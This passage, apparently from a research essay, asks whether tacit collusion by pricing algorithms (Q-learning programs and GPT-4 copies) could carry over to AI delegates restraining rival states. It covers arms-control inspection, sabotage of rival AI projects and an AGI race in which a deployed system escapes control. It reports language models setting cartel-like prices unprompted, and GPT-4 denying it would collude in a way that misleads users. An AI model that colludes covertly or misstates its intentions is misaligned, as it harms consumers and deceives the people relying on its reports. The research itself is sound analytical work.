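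Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this worry has its full effect only between two states. When there are several states of similar size, one that refuses a beneficial deal falls behind all those that accept such deals. Extra players may therefore ease this obstacle between states, even though they make collusion between firms harder. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that a state minds its rival's gain if the rival could use it to attack successfully, and minds it much less if the losses from war would deter everyone from starting one. On that view, k depends on how vulnerable governments are rather than being a fixed trait of theirs, and measures that make attack unprofitable should also lower k.

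### Monitoring that reveals too much

Anyone can read a petrol station's prices, but states hide their arms. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete and ask why a state that wants to prove its compliance so rarely lets the other side inspect its arms.

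In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Each attempt to arm has a cost and some chance of success, and monitoring catches each failed attempt with some probability. With a discount factor close to 1, the arming state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose a state's attempt to acquire new weapons succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches a failed attempt with probability τ. S is the benefit the state loses if the deal collapses, G is its gain from the new weapons, and k is now the cost of an attempt. With S = 2, G = 20 and k = 0.1, monitoring has to catch about 42% of failed attempts to deter the state if λ is 5%, and about 94% if λ is 10%. A state that can arm quickly is more likely to succeed, so it needs much closer monitoring.

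A state that opens its sites to inspectors raises τ, but the inspectors may learn how to attack the base they are visiting, or how weak the rest of the army is. A deal has to be transparent enough to reassure the monitoring state and secret enough to keep the inspected state safe. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, even if cheating could bring a sudden, decisive advantage. When inspections reveal a lot, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both sides.

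Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. The outside world took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which each could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in nearly every Cold War negotiation they examine. The rivalries in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases show that governments took the problem seriously, but not how many of the failed negotiations would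 have succeeded without it.

Rivals who practice tacit restraint do not negotiate, so they usually have to rely on what each can see without the other's help. A state could open its sites without being asked, but it would have to guess how much access would satisfy its rival, and it could not take back what the rival learned. Tacit restraint is therefore most plausible for large, distinctive objects such as warships.

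Software is close to the opposite extreme. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive if a capability is small, quick to produce, easy to deploy at many sites or similar to civilian goods, and a cyber weapon has all of these features. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the further dilemma that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit the military ones also risk limiting things they value. With an AI model, unlike a missile, an inspector could also acquire the weapon during the inspection by copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

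Some parts of AI development are easier to see. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a giant government computing project easily, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or training a military system. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems could inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility complied. An inspector that reliably revealed nothing else would remove the conflict between transparency and security. Unlike tacit collusion, this arrangement would require the two sides to communicate, because they would first have to agree on the inspector's design and satisfy themselves that neither had tampered with it.

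In a book about when adversaries agree to limit arms, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states to negotiate. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then hedge by writing lightly monitored agreements. This suggests that states think an unspoken understanding may not outlast the people who reached it.

### The case for optimism

These difficulties are greater in some rivalries than in others. Jervis argued that the security dilemma nearly disappears if defence is easier than attack and each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

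A numerical example illustrates his argument about arms races. Suppose one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of offence. One side spends 10 billion dollars on new forces, the other restores its security with 5 billion, the first responds with 2.5 billion, and so on. The responses shrink, and total spending approaches 20 billion. If offsetting each dollar took 1.20 dollars instead, each response would be larger than the last and the race would have no natural end.

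When defence has the advantage, a frightened state also has more time. In 1914 the European armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so each felt great pressure to attack. The navies felt no such pressure, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet that stayed at home. The generals were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders on land an overwhelming advantage. Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can therefore matter more than which one actually does.

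AI delegates may not work under such favourable conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Offensive and defensive software can also be hard to tell apart, since a program that finds flaws in a state's own systems for engineers to repair will find flaws in its rival's systems too.

Jervis thought states could also cooperate more easily by breaking a large transaction into small ones. In the earlier example of a sudden gain, a deviator would lose 20 from permanent conflict, too little to deter it from taking a prize worth 50. But if it could take only one fifth of the prize at a time, it would gain 10 from a grab and lose 20 from the conflict that followed. Jervis believed that wars between satisfied powers would be much more common if international politics did not usually consist of many small transactions.

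Axelrod and Keohane's (1985) *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* similarly argues that, in both economic and military affairs, the prospect of future dealings supports cooperation best when the players look far ahead, the stakes recur regularly, information about others' actions is reliable and news of any change arrives quickly. None of these conditions is specific to trade, so a military rivalry that meets them should be able to support restraint, and a market that lacks them may not support collusion.

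Restraint between some states may also be easier than collusion between firms. A firm always earns more, at least briefly, by undercutting a rival that keeps its price high, whereas a state that wants only to be safe gains nothing by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Two such states are in a stag hunt, so mutual confidence is enough to sustain restraint. An AI delegate that faithfully served such a state would have no incentive to break that restraint.

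### Fear between states that want only safety

The weak point in this argument is the expectation that the other side will hold back, because governments cannot read each other's motives and a small suspicion can grow.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two sides, each of which almost certainly prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that either side will arm whatever the other does. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides are certain to arm.

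The stag hunt payoffs can illustrate how this happens. Suppose each government gets an extra benefit x from arming, which only it knows, and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.05. The roughly 5% of governments with an x above 1 arm even if they are sure that their rival will not. The rest would hold back if they could be certain of the other side. But they know about the 5%, and that risk leads those with an x just below 1 to arm too, which raises the share that arms to 14%. The others have to allow for this larger share, so it rises to 31%, then 64%, and then 100%, even though no government has misunderstood anything and 95% would have preferred peace.

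In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if aggressive types are rare enough, exchanging messages before deciding whether to arm can stop the spiral and bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, even though the messages are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. This result supports diplomacy, but it undermines the claim that tacit collusion carries over to security rivalry, because that claim assumes AI delegates can cooperate without communicating.

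Kydd (2005), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, describes how states can build trust through actions. A state can make a concession that would hardly hurt a peaceful government but that an aggressive one would be reluctant to make, and if the rival reciprocates, both can go further. AI delegates could do this without exchanging messages. The method works less well as the final prize grows. Patell and Guest point out that if dominance is valuable enough, an aggressive state will make the same concessions, wait until it is in a position to win, and then renege.

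Governments can also fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the case in which neither did. A delegate that learned from such records, or whose principal gave it only those three cases to compare, could repeat the omission quickly.

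In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Lipson (1984) thought that the logic of repeated games covers both fields but fits economic relations much better. A state whose trading partner breaks a promise loses some money and can retaliate next year. In security affairs, a single betrayal can be swift and disastrous, monitoring is harder, and governments are more inclined to treat the other side's gain as their own loss. In the terms used here, security rivalry tends to have a lower σ, noisier information and a higher k. But a trade dispute over a vital supply may resemble a military one, and two well-protected nuclear powers may have more time to respond to each other than Lipson's contrast implies.

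### Two views of an AI race

A race to build superintelligence is the hardest test of the argument, because many people expect the winner to dominate everyone else. If they are right, W would be very high and σ close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues still expect a stable stand-off, while Tan, an economist, expects the rivals to race even at the risk of destroying themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They describe measures that escalate from espionage and covert interference in training to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think this stand-off is already the default and requires no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states recognize how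 vulnerable they all are, which comes close to a claim of tacit restraint.

Unlike retaliation at the petrol stations, sabotage happens before the deviation pays off. The chance that it succeeds in time therefore replaces σ in the formula, and it doesn't matter whether the rival could still respond after losing the race. If a failed project returns both sides to ordinary conflict, worth 1, and victory is worth 5, that chance has to be at least 50% to deter deviation. If victory is worth 100, it has to be about 98%. Sabotage has to be far more certain than nuclear retaliation because it is a mild punishment by comparison.

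Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so an attacker can pass sabotage off as an ordinary malfunction. But a government that blames its own engineers for the failure will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues also insist that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and they want rival states to clarify the escalation ladder, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their data centres. So even if the stand-off begins without communication, keeping it stable would require a lot of it.

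In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the race has to be so extreme. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans in every kind of thinking.) They model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for being left behind, where only the order of the numbers matters. They question whether the winner could dominate the losers, and they argue that one state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. They also warn of preventive war, because a state that believes its rival is about to win everything has a motive to attack. If the loser can recover, W falls, σ rises and the contest looks more like an ordinary repeated one.

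Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that it cannot. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth V. With probability 1 − π the system escapes control and both players lose D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

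The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I ÷ π. If I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 100, a player prefers to lead once V passes 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 26.25. At V = 10, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20, so each player prefers to lead. Raising D to 1,000 lifts the break-even point to about 251 but leaves the threshold for leading at 1.25. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

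In Tan's model of the AI race, waiting does not protect a state. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, where a state that holds back survives because its ability to strike back deters the other side. Its payoff for waiting is about 0 instead of −20, so D no longer cancels out, and a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

This conclusion depends on how the follower's payoff is defined, which is what a player gets if it waits and its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than −13. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reaches a different result. In that model, the players choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable if the danger of losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will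 accelerate regardless. Tan's result is therefore a warning about what happens once each side has given up on the other's restraint, not evidence that restraint could never have begun.

In Tan's account, better monitoring helps only for a time. While both sides can see that neither is close to deployment, they can take the time to be careful. Once one sees the other approaching the finish, it may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the prize. With the figures above, that share would have to be about 49% to delay deployment until it benefited the two players together, and someone would have to make the winner hand it over. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the side that is falling behind can instead sabotage its rival's project. Whether it can do so in time depends on how early it can tell that the project is nearing completion.

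## Experiments with learning pricing algorithms

The claim that tacit collusion carries over from pricing algorithms to states assumes that learning algorithms can arrive at restraint on their own. The evidence for this comes mostly from simulated markets, in which simple programs set prices against each other hundreds of thousands of times. Economists broadly agree that such programs often end up charging high prices, but they disagree about whether the threat of retaliation keeps the prices high. The claim about states depends on the threat having that effect.

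### How a Q-learning program sets prices

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a method by which a program finds out through trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit the program will earn if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. In every period the program goes through the same steps:

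1. It looks up the row for the current situation.
2. It usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random in order to explore.
3. It records the profit it earned and the situation that follows.
4. It adjusts the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row)

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. Suppose an entry stands at 5, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The program earns 0.30 and moves to a row whose highest entry is 5.2. The new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the entry moves 15% of the way from 5 to 5.24, reaching 5.036. Q-learning is slow because each experience updates only one entry.

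Watkins devised Q-learning in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an environment whose rules do not change. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption. No general theorem guarantees that two Q-learning programs will settle on stable strategies, or that those strategies will be good.

### High prices in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set two such programs against each other in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The sellers have equal costs and slightly different products. Each chooses among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price (about 1.47) to just above the monopoly price (about 1.92). A program's memory covers only the two prices from the previous period, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. The programs have no information about demand, cannot communicate and have no instruction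 to cooperate.

At first the programs choose prices at random. In the main version of the experiment, the share of random choices falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and to 2% after a million. A session ends once neither program's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row.

The collusion index, measured by profit, averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions of the main version and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In just over a quarter of sessions, both programs ended up charging the same constant price. In 37% they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest they cycled between prices.

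Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to discover that undercutting pays. They did this by making retaliation useless or impossible. When they lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, slightly below the level at which a trigger strategy could sustain the monopoly price, the profit index fell to 0.16. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit.

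Calvano and colleagues then took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers interpreted this pattern as a price war followed by a return to cooperation. Permanent punishment never appeared, presumably because programs that experiment would soon have triggered it by accident.

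The best argument that the programs were punishing price cuts comes from small cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before raising them again. Punishment would be expected to produce this further drop, which is harder to explain if prices were simply drifting back to the level where they had settled.

The results held up, though less strongly, when they changed the market.

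| Change to the market | Collusion index, measured by profit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Large random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Theory predicts a decline as the number of sellers grows, but part of the decline here comes from the difficulty of learning. With four sellers, the table has more than 750,000 entries. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, their index rose to nearly 0.75. A seller that repeatedly entered and left the market was more disruptive. Each program's strategy was a best response to the other's in fewer than a tenth of those sessions, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

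Calzolari and colleagues found that poor monitoring weakens collusion but doesn't eliminate it. Sivachandran and Paleja repeated the comparison with programs that choose how much to produce in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), and again found that imperfect monitoring only partly reduced collusion.

The programs needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier. At one price change an hour, a typical run of 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Firms could do much of this training in a simulator beforehand, if what a program learns against one rival is useful against another.

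### High prices without retaliation

Several economists doubt that retaliation explains these results. The programs may instead explore too little. A program that stops experimenting early may miss a lower price that would earn more, and in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) reach a similar diagnosis. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, studied programs designed to maximize only immediate profit, so future retaliation could not influence them. The high prices arose because ordinary Q-learning left some prices untested. Competition returned when the programs updated their estimates for every price in each period, including prices they had not charged.

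Calvano and colleagues knew of this danger. Waltman and Kaymak had reported in 2008 that Q-learning programs restricted their output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, which cannot be collusion as economists define it. Calvano and colleagues tested programs with no memory, and programs that gave little or no weight to future profits, to rule out the same failure in the pricing experiment.

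Another explanation, which does not require either program to threaten the other, is that the two programs' estimates become linked. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. Roughly, while the programs undercut each other, each one's estimate of the value of undercutting falls, because they are in the same price war. Once the estimates have fallen far enough, both programs tend to switch to the high price at about the same time. Both earn well there until one tries a lower price that turns out to be more profitable. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), phases of cooperation and defection then alternate, provided the programs make a moderate share of their choices at random.

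High prices can be stable even when one seller never reacts to its rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied pricing programs with no "swap regret", meaning that a program could not have earned more, in hindsight, by replacing every use of one price with some other price. When two of these programs compete, prices end up competitive. Quanta Magazine explains that prices can end up high if one of them instead faces a seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution in which very high prices are common. The learning program then does well by charging high prices too, and the random seller profits by occasionally undercutting it. The two earn nearly the same, and neither would gain by switching to another algorithm.

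Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reply that the two sellers cannot both pass a strict version of the no-regret test while prices stay high. A regulator who tested both would catch the random seller. This matters for competition law, but it does not support the claim that collusion carries over to security rivalry between states, since neither seller in this example is deterring the other.

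### Testing the programs with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment explanation directly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs together in the market of the 2020 experiment, then switched learning off, which left each program as a fixed table. The collusion index measured by price averaged 0.669. If both sellers charged the corresponding price, the index measured by profit would be about 0.87, so they reproduced the original result.

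They reproduced the price war as well. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Both sellers then went back to their earlier prices in 98% of pairs, on average within five periods.

Next they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A seller trying to protect high prices has little reason to punish such a move, but in 960 pairs the rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51 and then recovered. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern. The pattern is not conclusive, because a punishment rule can respond to any departure from the expected prices, including an increase.

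The return to high prices was weak evidence of forgiveness. When both sellers' tables are fixed, a given pair of prices always leads to the same next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, every possible starting point led to the same final pattern, so those sellers would return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen almost the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. But sellers using tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Training made the return more reliable and cut its average time from 14 periods to five.

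A program that had learned to avoid retaliation should cooperate with a rival that retaliates. To test this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with a rival that charged a high price until it was first undercut, then punished forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this rival and set off a permanent price war. The table that stores a program's strategy was large enough to hold a better one. When the researchers wrote two punishment rules into it by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, both worked as intended.

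They also calculated the best possible deviation. Undercutting for one period and then returning to the learned strategy was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment. But a seller with access to its rival's table could raise its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by planning its whole sequence of prices around the rival's reactions. At least one seller could gain this way in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting before they found the profitable deviations.

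This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could gain by changing its strategy, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only a single change of price, starting from prices the programs actually charged. An opponent who keeps deviating can lead the program into situations it rarely met in training, where its table is unreliable. If they have read the procedure correctly, both findings can be true.

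The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million periods, with regular restarts, instead of continuing until their strategies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but training until strategies are stable evidently removes some of the weakness.

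### New partners

In the test that matters most for the claim that tacit collusion carries over to states, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired programs from different training runs 2,000 times, with learning still switched off. The collusion index, measured by price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In 7% of the new pairs, prices were below the Nash level.

All the programs had trained in the same market, with the same method and settings. They differed only in their training partners and in the random choices made during training. Even when programs that had settled on identical prices with their original partners were paired with each other, the index was only 0.138. These programs had not learned compatible responses for returning to the shared price.

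Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the programs kept learning. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 when the programs met new partners, which is close to what the later price figure implies. It then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. This result is more hopeful because it suggests that experienced programs can learn to collude with a new partner fairly quickly. But a tenth of the original time is still tens of thousands of periods, during which the sellers earn less and repeatedly undercut each other.

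Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarize, found the same collapse in a version with 20 prices. They also found that collusion did carry over to new partners if each program could remember only its own last price. Such a program cannot detect a rival's price cut, so it cannot retaliate. The programs therefore carried over just a habit of charging high prices, which a rival could presumably study and exploit.

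### What still speaks for retaliation

The evidence against retaliation is strong for this kind of program, but it leaves some of the original findings unexplained. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept δ at 0.95 throughout, so they did not test why collusion weakens when the programs give less weight to future profits. A theory of punishment predicts this weakening, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that changing δ also changes how fast the programs effectively learn, so it is not clear evidence of punishment. The extra price drop after a small cut is less puzzling, because nothing about a lookup table requires prices to return directly to their earlier level.

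In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), the same four economists defend their interpretation. They accept that some high prices are spurious, for instance when a program starts with unrealistically optimistic estimates, but classify the collusion in their 2020 experiment as genuine. A fair compromise is that the programs deter simple price cuts but not a well-planned series of cuts.

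Sivachandran and Paleja tried to remove retaliation. Their method reduces a program's reward whenever its choice of price depends on whether the rival has just undercut it. The method also gives each program invented experiences, five in every 100 periods, in which the program undercuts and nobody responds. Together, the two measures lowered the profit-based collusion index from 0.88 to almost zero.

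Neither measure was enough alone. Penalizing retaliation restored competition only in part, and adding invented experiences of successful undercutting made almost no difference. High prices therefore seem to depend on both retaliation and the programs' lack of such experience. The experiment does not establish what the programs had originally learned. Sivachandran and Paleja treat punishment as a modelling assumption, based on the price wars in the 2020 experiment. They also forced trained programs to undercut and measured how the rivals responded, but the meaning of a price drop after a forced cut is itself in dispute. Their penalty would also disrupt any other pattern in which one program's prices depend on the other's.

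More advanced learning methods may produce something closer to real punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced the tables with neural networks that can choose any price within a range and generalize from one price to similar ones. In 100 simulated duopolies, the programs learned within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices. The average collusion index, measured by profit, was about 0.30, well below that of the simpler programs. Runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

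In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was not profitable. In the other tests, the gain was usually no more than a few hundredths of a percent. In a run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after a small deviation but stayed near the competitive level after a large one. This looks more like deterrence than the Q-learning pairs' behaviour does, because most of those pairs returned to the same prices from any starting point.

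These results need some caution because the share of unprofitable deviations was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. It fell to 29% by 30,000 periods, then rose only to 36% as some programs learned to defend higher prices. Frick also tested short deviations rather than the best possible plan, and left rematching for later work. Another learning method in the same study reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, but it charged high prices regardless of what the rival did, so faster learning does not necessarily lead to retaliation.

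Simulations of financial markets suggest that how algorithms come to collude depends on how noisy prices are. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied Q-learning programs that trade on private information about an asset. The programs earn more together if each trades cautiously, because cautious trading reveals less to the market. Dou and colleagues found that the programs came to trade this way by two routes. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to respond to suspicious price movements with aggressive trading, much as in the theory of Green and Porter. When noise was heavy, a few unlucky losses led the programs to give up aggressive trading, so they never discovered that it would have been profitable. Military intelligence is often noisy, so restraint between AI delegates might well arise in the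 second way. It would then last only until one side discovered that it could gain by acting more aggressively.

### Delegates that have never met

The pricing programs learned to collude with the same partner they later faced. Rival states would train their algorithms separately and in secret, so the first real encounter would resemble pairing programs that had trained with different partners. When Q-learning programs were paired this way, collusion fell by four fifths, even though both sides had used the same training method. Two governments would probably use different methods, data and assumptions about what the other side wants.

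A state could train its delegate in a simulator, against copies of the delegate or a model of its rival. Calvano and colleagues explain why such training works better for some games than for others. Almost everything the program AlphaGo learned by playing Go against itself also worked against human opponents, because the two players' interests were directly opposed. But sellers who want to keep prices high have to coordinate, and different pairs coordinate in different ways. By the same reasoning, a delegate could learn in a military simulator to fight well against an unfamiliar enemy, but the restraint it learned there might not suit the enemy it eventually met.

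The delegates could not make up for this by learning while in use. In the main pricing experiment, each program makes about 250,000 random moves before it settles. If one of the 15 available moves were an attack, it would launch nearly 17,000 attacks. This is tolerable in a simulation because a seller can always retaliate, however often it is attacked. If each attack had a 1% chance of leaving the victim unable to respond, the chance that it could still respond after 1,000 attacks would be about one in 23,000.

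Without such experiments, delegates might still hold back because neither tries anything else. The Q-learning pairs kept their prices high for much the same reason, at least against the more elaborate deviations. But armed forces put great effort into finding a rival's weaknesses, and a seller's program has no analysts to do this. Planning a campaign around an enemy's expected reactions involves the same kind of calculation as the one that found a 17.5% gain. A state with a good model of its rival's delegate could do that calculation without ever having tried the move.

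The argument from separate training is weaker for rivalries made up of many small moves. States probe each other's computer networks constantly, and a single intrusion rarely disables the victim. Over thousands of such encounters, delegates that kept learning could adapt to each other as the rematched sellers did. They would still need reasonably clear information about each other's moves, and both governments would have to leave their systems in place for long enough, because each major update to one delegate would give the other a new partner to adapt to.

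The argument also applies most directly to programs that start with no knowledge and learn from their own mistakes. Two people who have never met can often cooperate at once, because each can guess what the other will consider reasonable. A delegate built on a language model might be able to do the same, since it has already learned from human writing about bargaining, price wars and deterrence.

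## Language models setting prices against each other

A large language model is trained on a vast body of human writing to predict text, and then trained to follow instructions. It is a more plausible AI delegate than a Q-learning program. It starts with general knowledge, so it does not need to train against the rival it will face. A government could give it goals in ordinary words, and it could write down its reasons for each move. In pricing experiments, language models have reached high prices within a few dozen periods, sometimes when competing with models from other companies.

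### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning programs. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each copy received its seller's unit cost, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. Each copy was instructed to seek the highest long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a program. The copies could not exchange messages.

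Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines. The profit prompt told the model to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The volume prompt said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and encouraged risky or aggressive experiments to gather data. They ran each version 21 times.

Prices ended up above the Nash level with both prompts. With the volume prompt they averaged 1.69, which gives a collusion index of about 0.5 measured by price and 0.55 by profit. With the profit prompt they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The remark about selling more changed the prompt's emphasis, and that was enough to shift prices across the market. It gave the model no new information, because GPT-4 also answered correctly under the profit prompt when the researchers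 asked whether undercutting sells more.

When one seller had the profit prompt and the other the volume prompt, both still earned more than they would have under competition. But the seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. The seller with the profit prompt set lower prices than it did against a copy with the same prompt, though not low enough to remove its rival's advantage.

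The result also appeared in a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The collusion index was about 0.7 measured by price and 0.43 measured by profit. The profit index is normally higher, so in some runs prices were probably too high or too unequal to be very profitable.

They also tested whether the model would compete harder if it gave less weight to future profit, as the theory of repeated games predicts. They changed the volume prompt to say that profit now is always preferable to profit later. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. This result is consistent with the theory, since the new wording fits a discount factor of 0.99 as well as one of 0.3, and a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 has good reason to avoid competing hard. But it suggests that a government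 could not easily control how much weight its delegate gives the future by describing the government's preferences in words. The model's plans also became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to later periods.

### Concern about price wars

The models may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans from the main experiment, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. These sentences are weak evidence by themselves, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choice.

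To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned each run to an early period, replaced the model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the model for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests removed the original notes, so the inserted sentences must have caused the difference, although 0.039 is only about 9% of the gap between the Nash price and the monopoly price.

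Actual retaliation was mild. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. Sellers also tended to stay near their own previous price, so the response to a lasting cut would build up to about 0.02. A seller at the monopoly price could therefore cut its price by 0.10 permanently and earn about 10% more, even after its rival responded. These are averages over ordinary price movements, and a large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and the direction of the response fits that interpretation, but a response this weak would not deter a seller that knew about it.

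The models' prices may therefore depend more on the expectation of a price war than on any readiness to start one. That can work as long as nobody tests the expectation. Much the same was true of the Q-learning programs.

Asking a model about its intentions is not much help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude or form a cartel, it answered that it would not. That answer may be accurate in the legal sense, because copies of the model set high prices without any agreement, but it would mislead a merchant who wanted to know whether the model would price competitively.

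### Sellers from different companies

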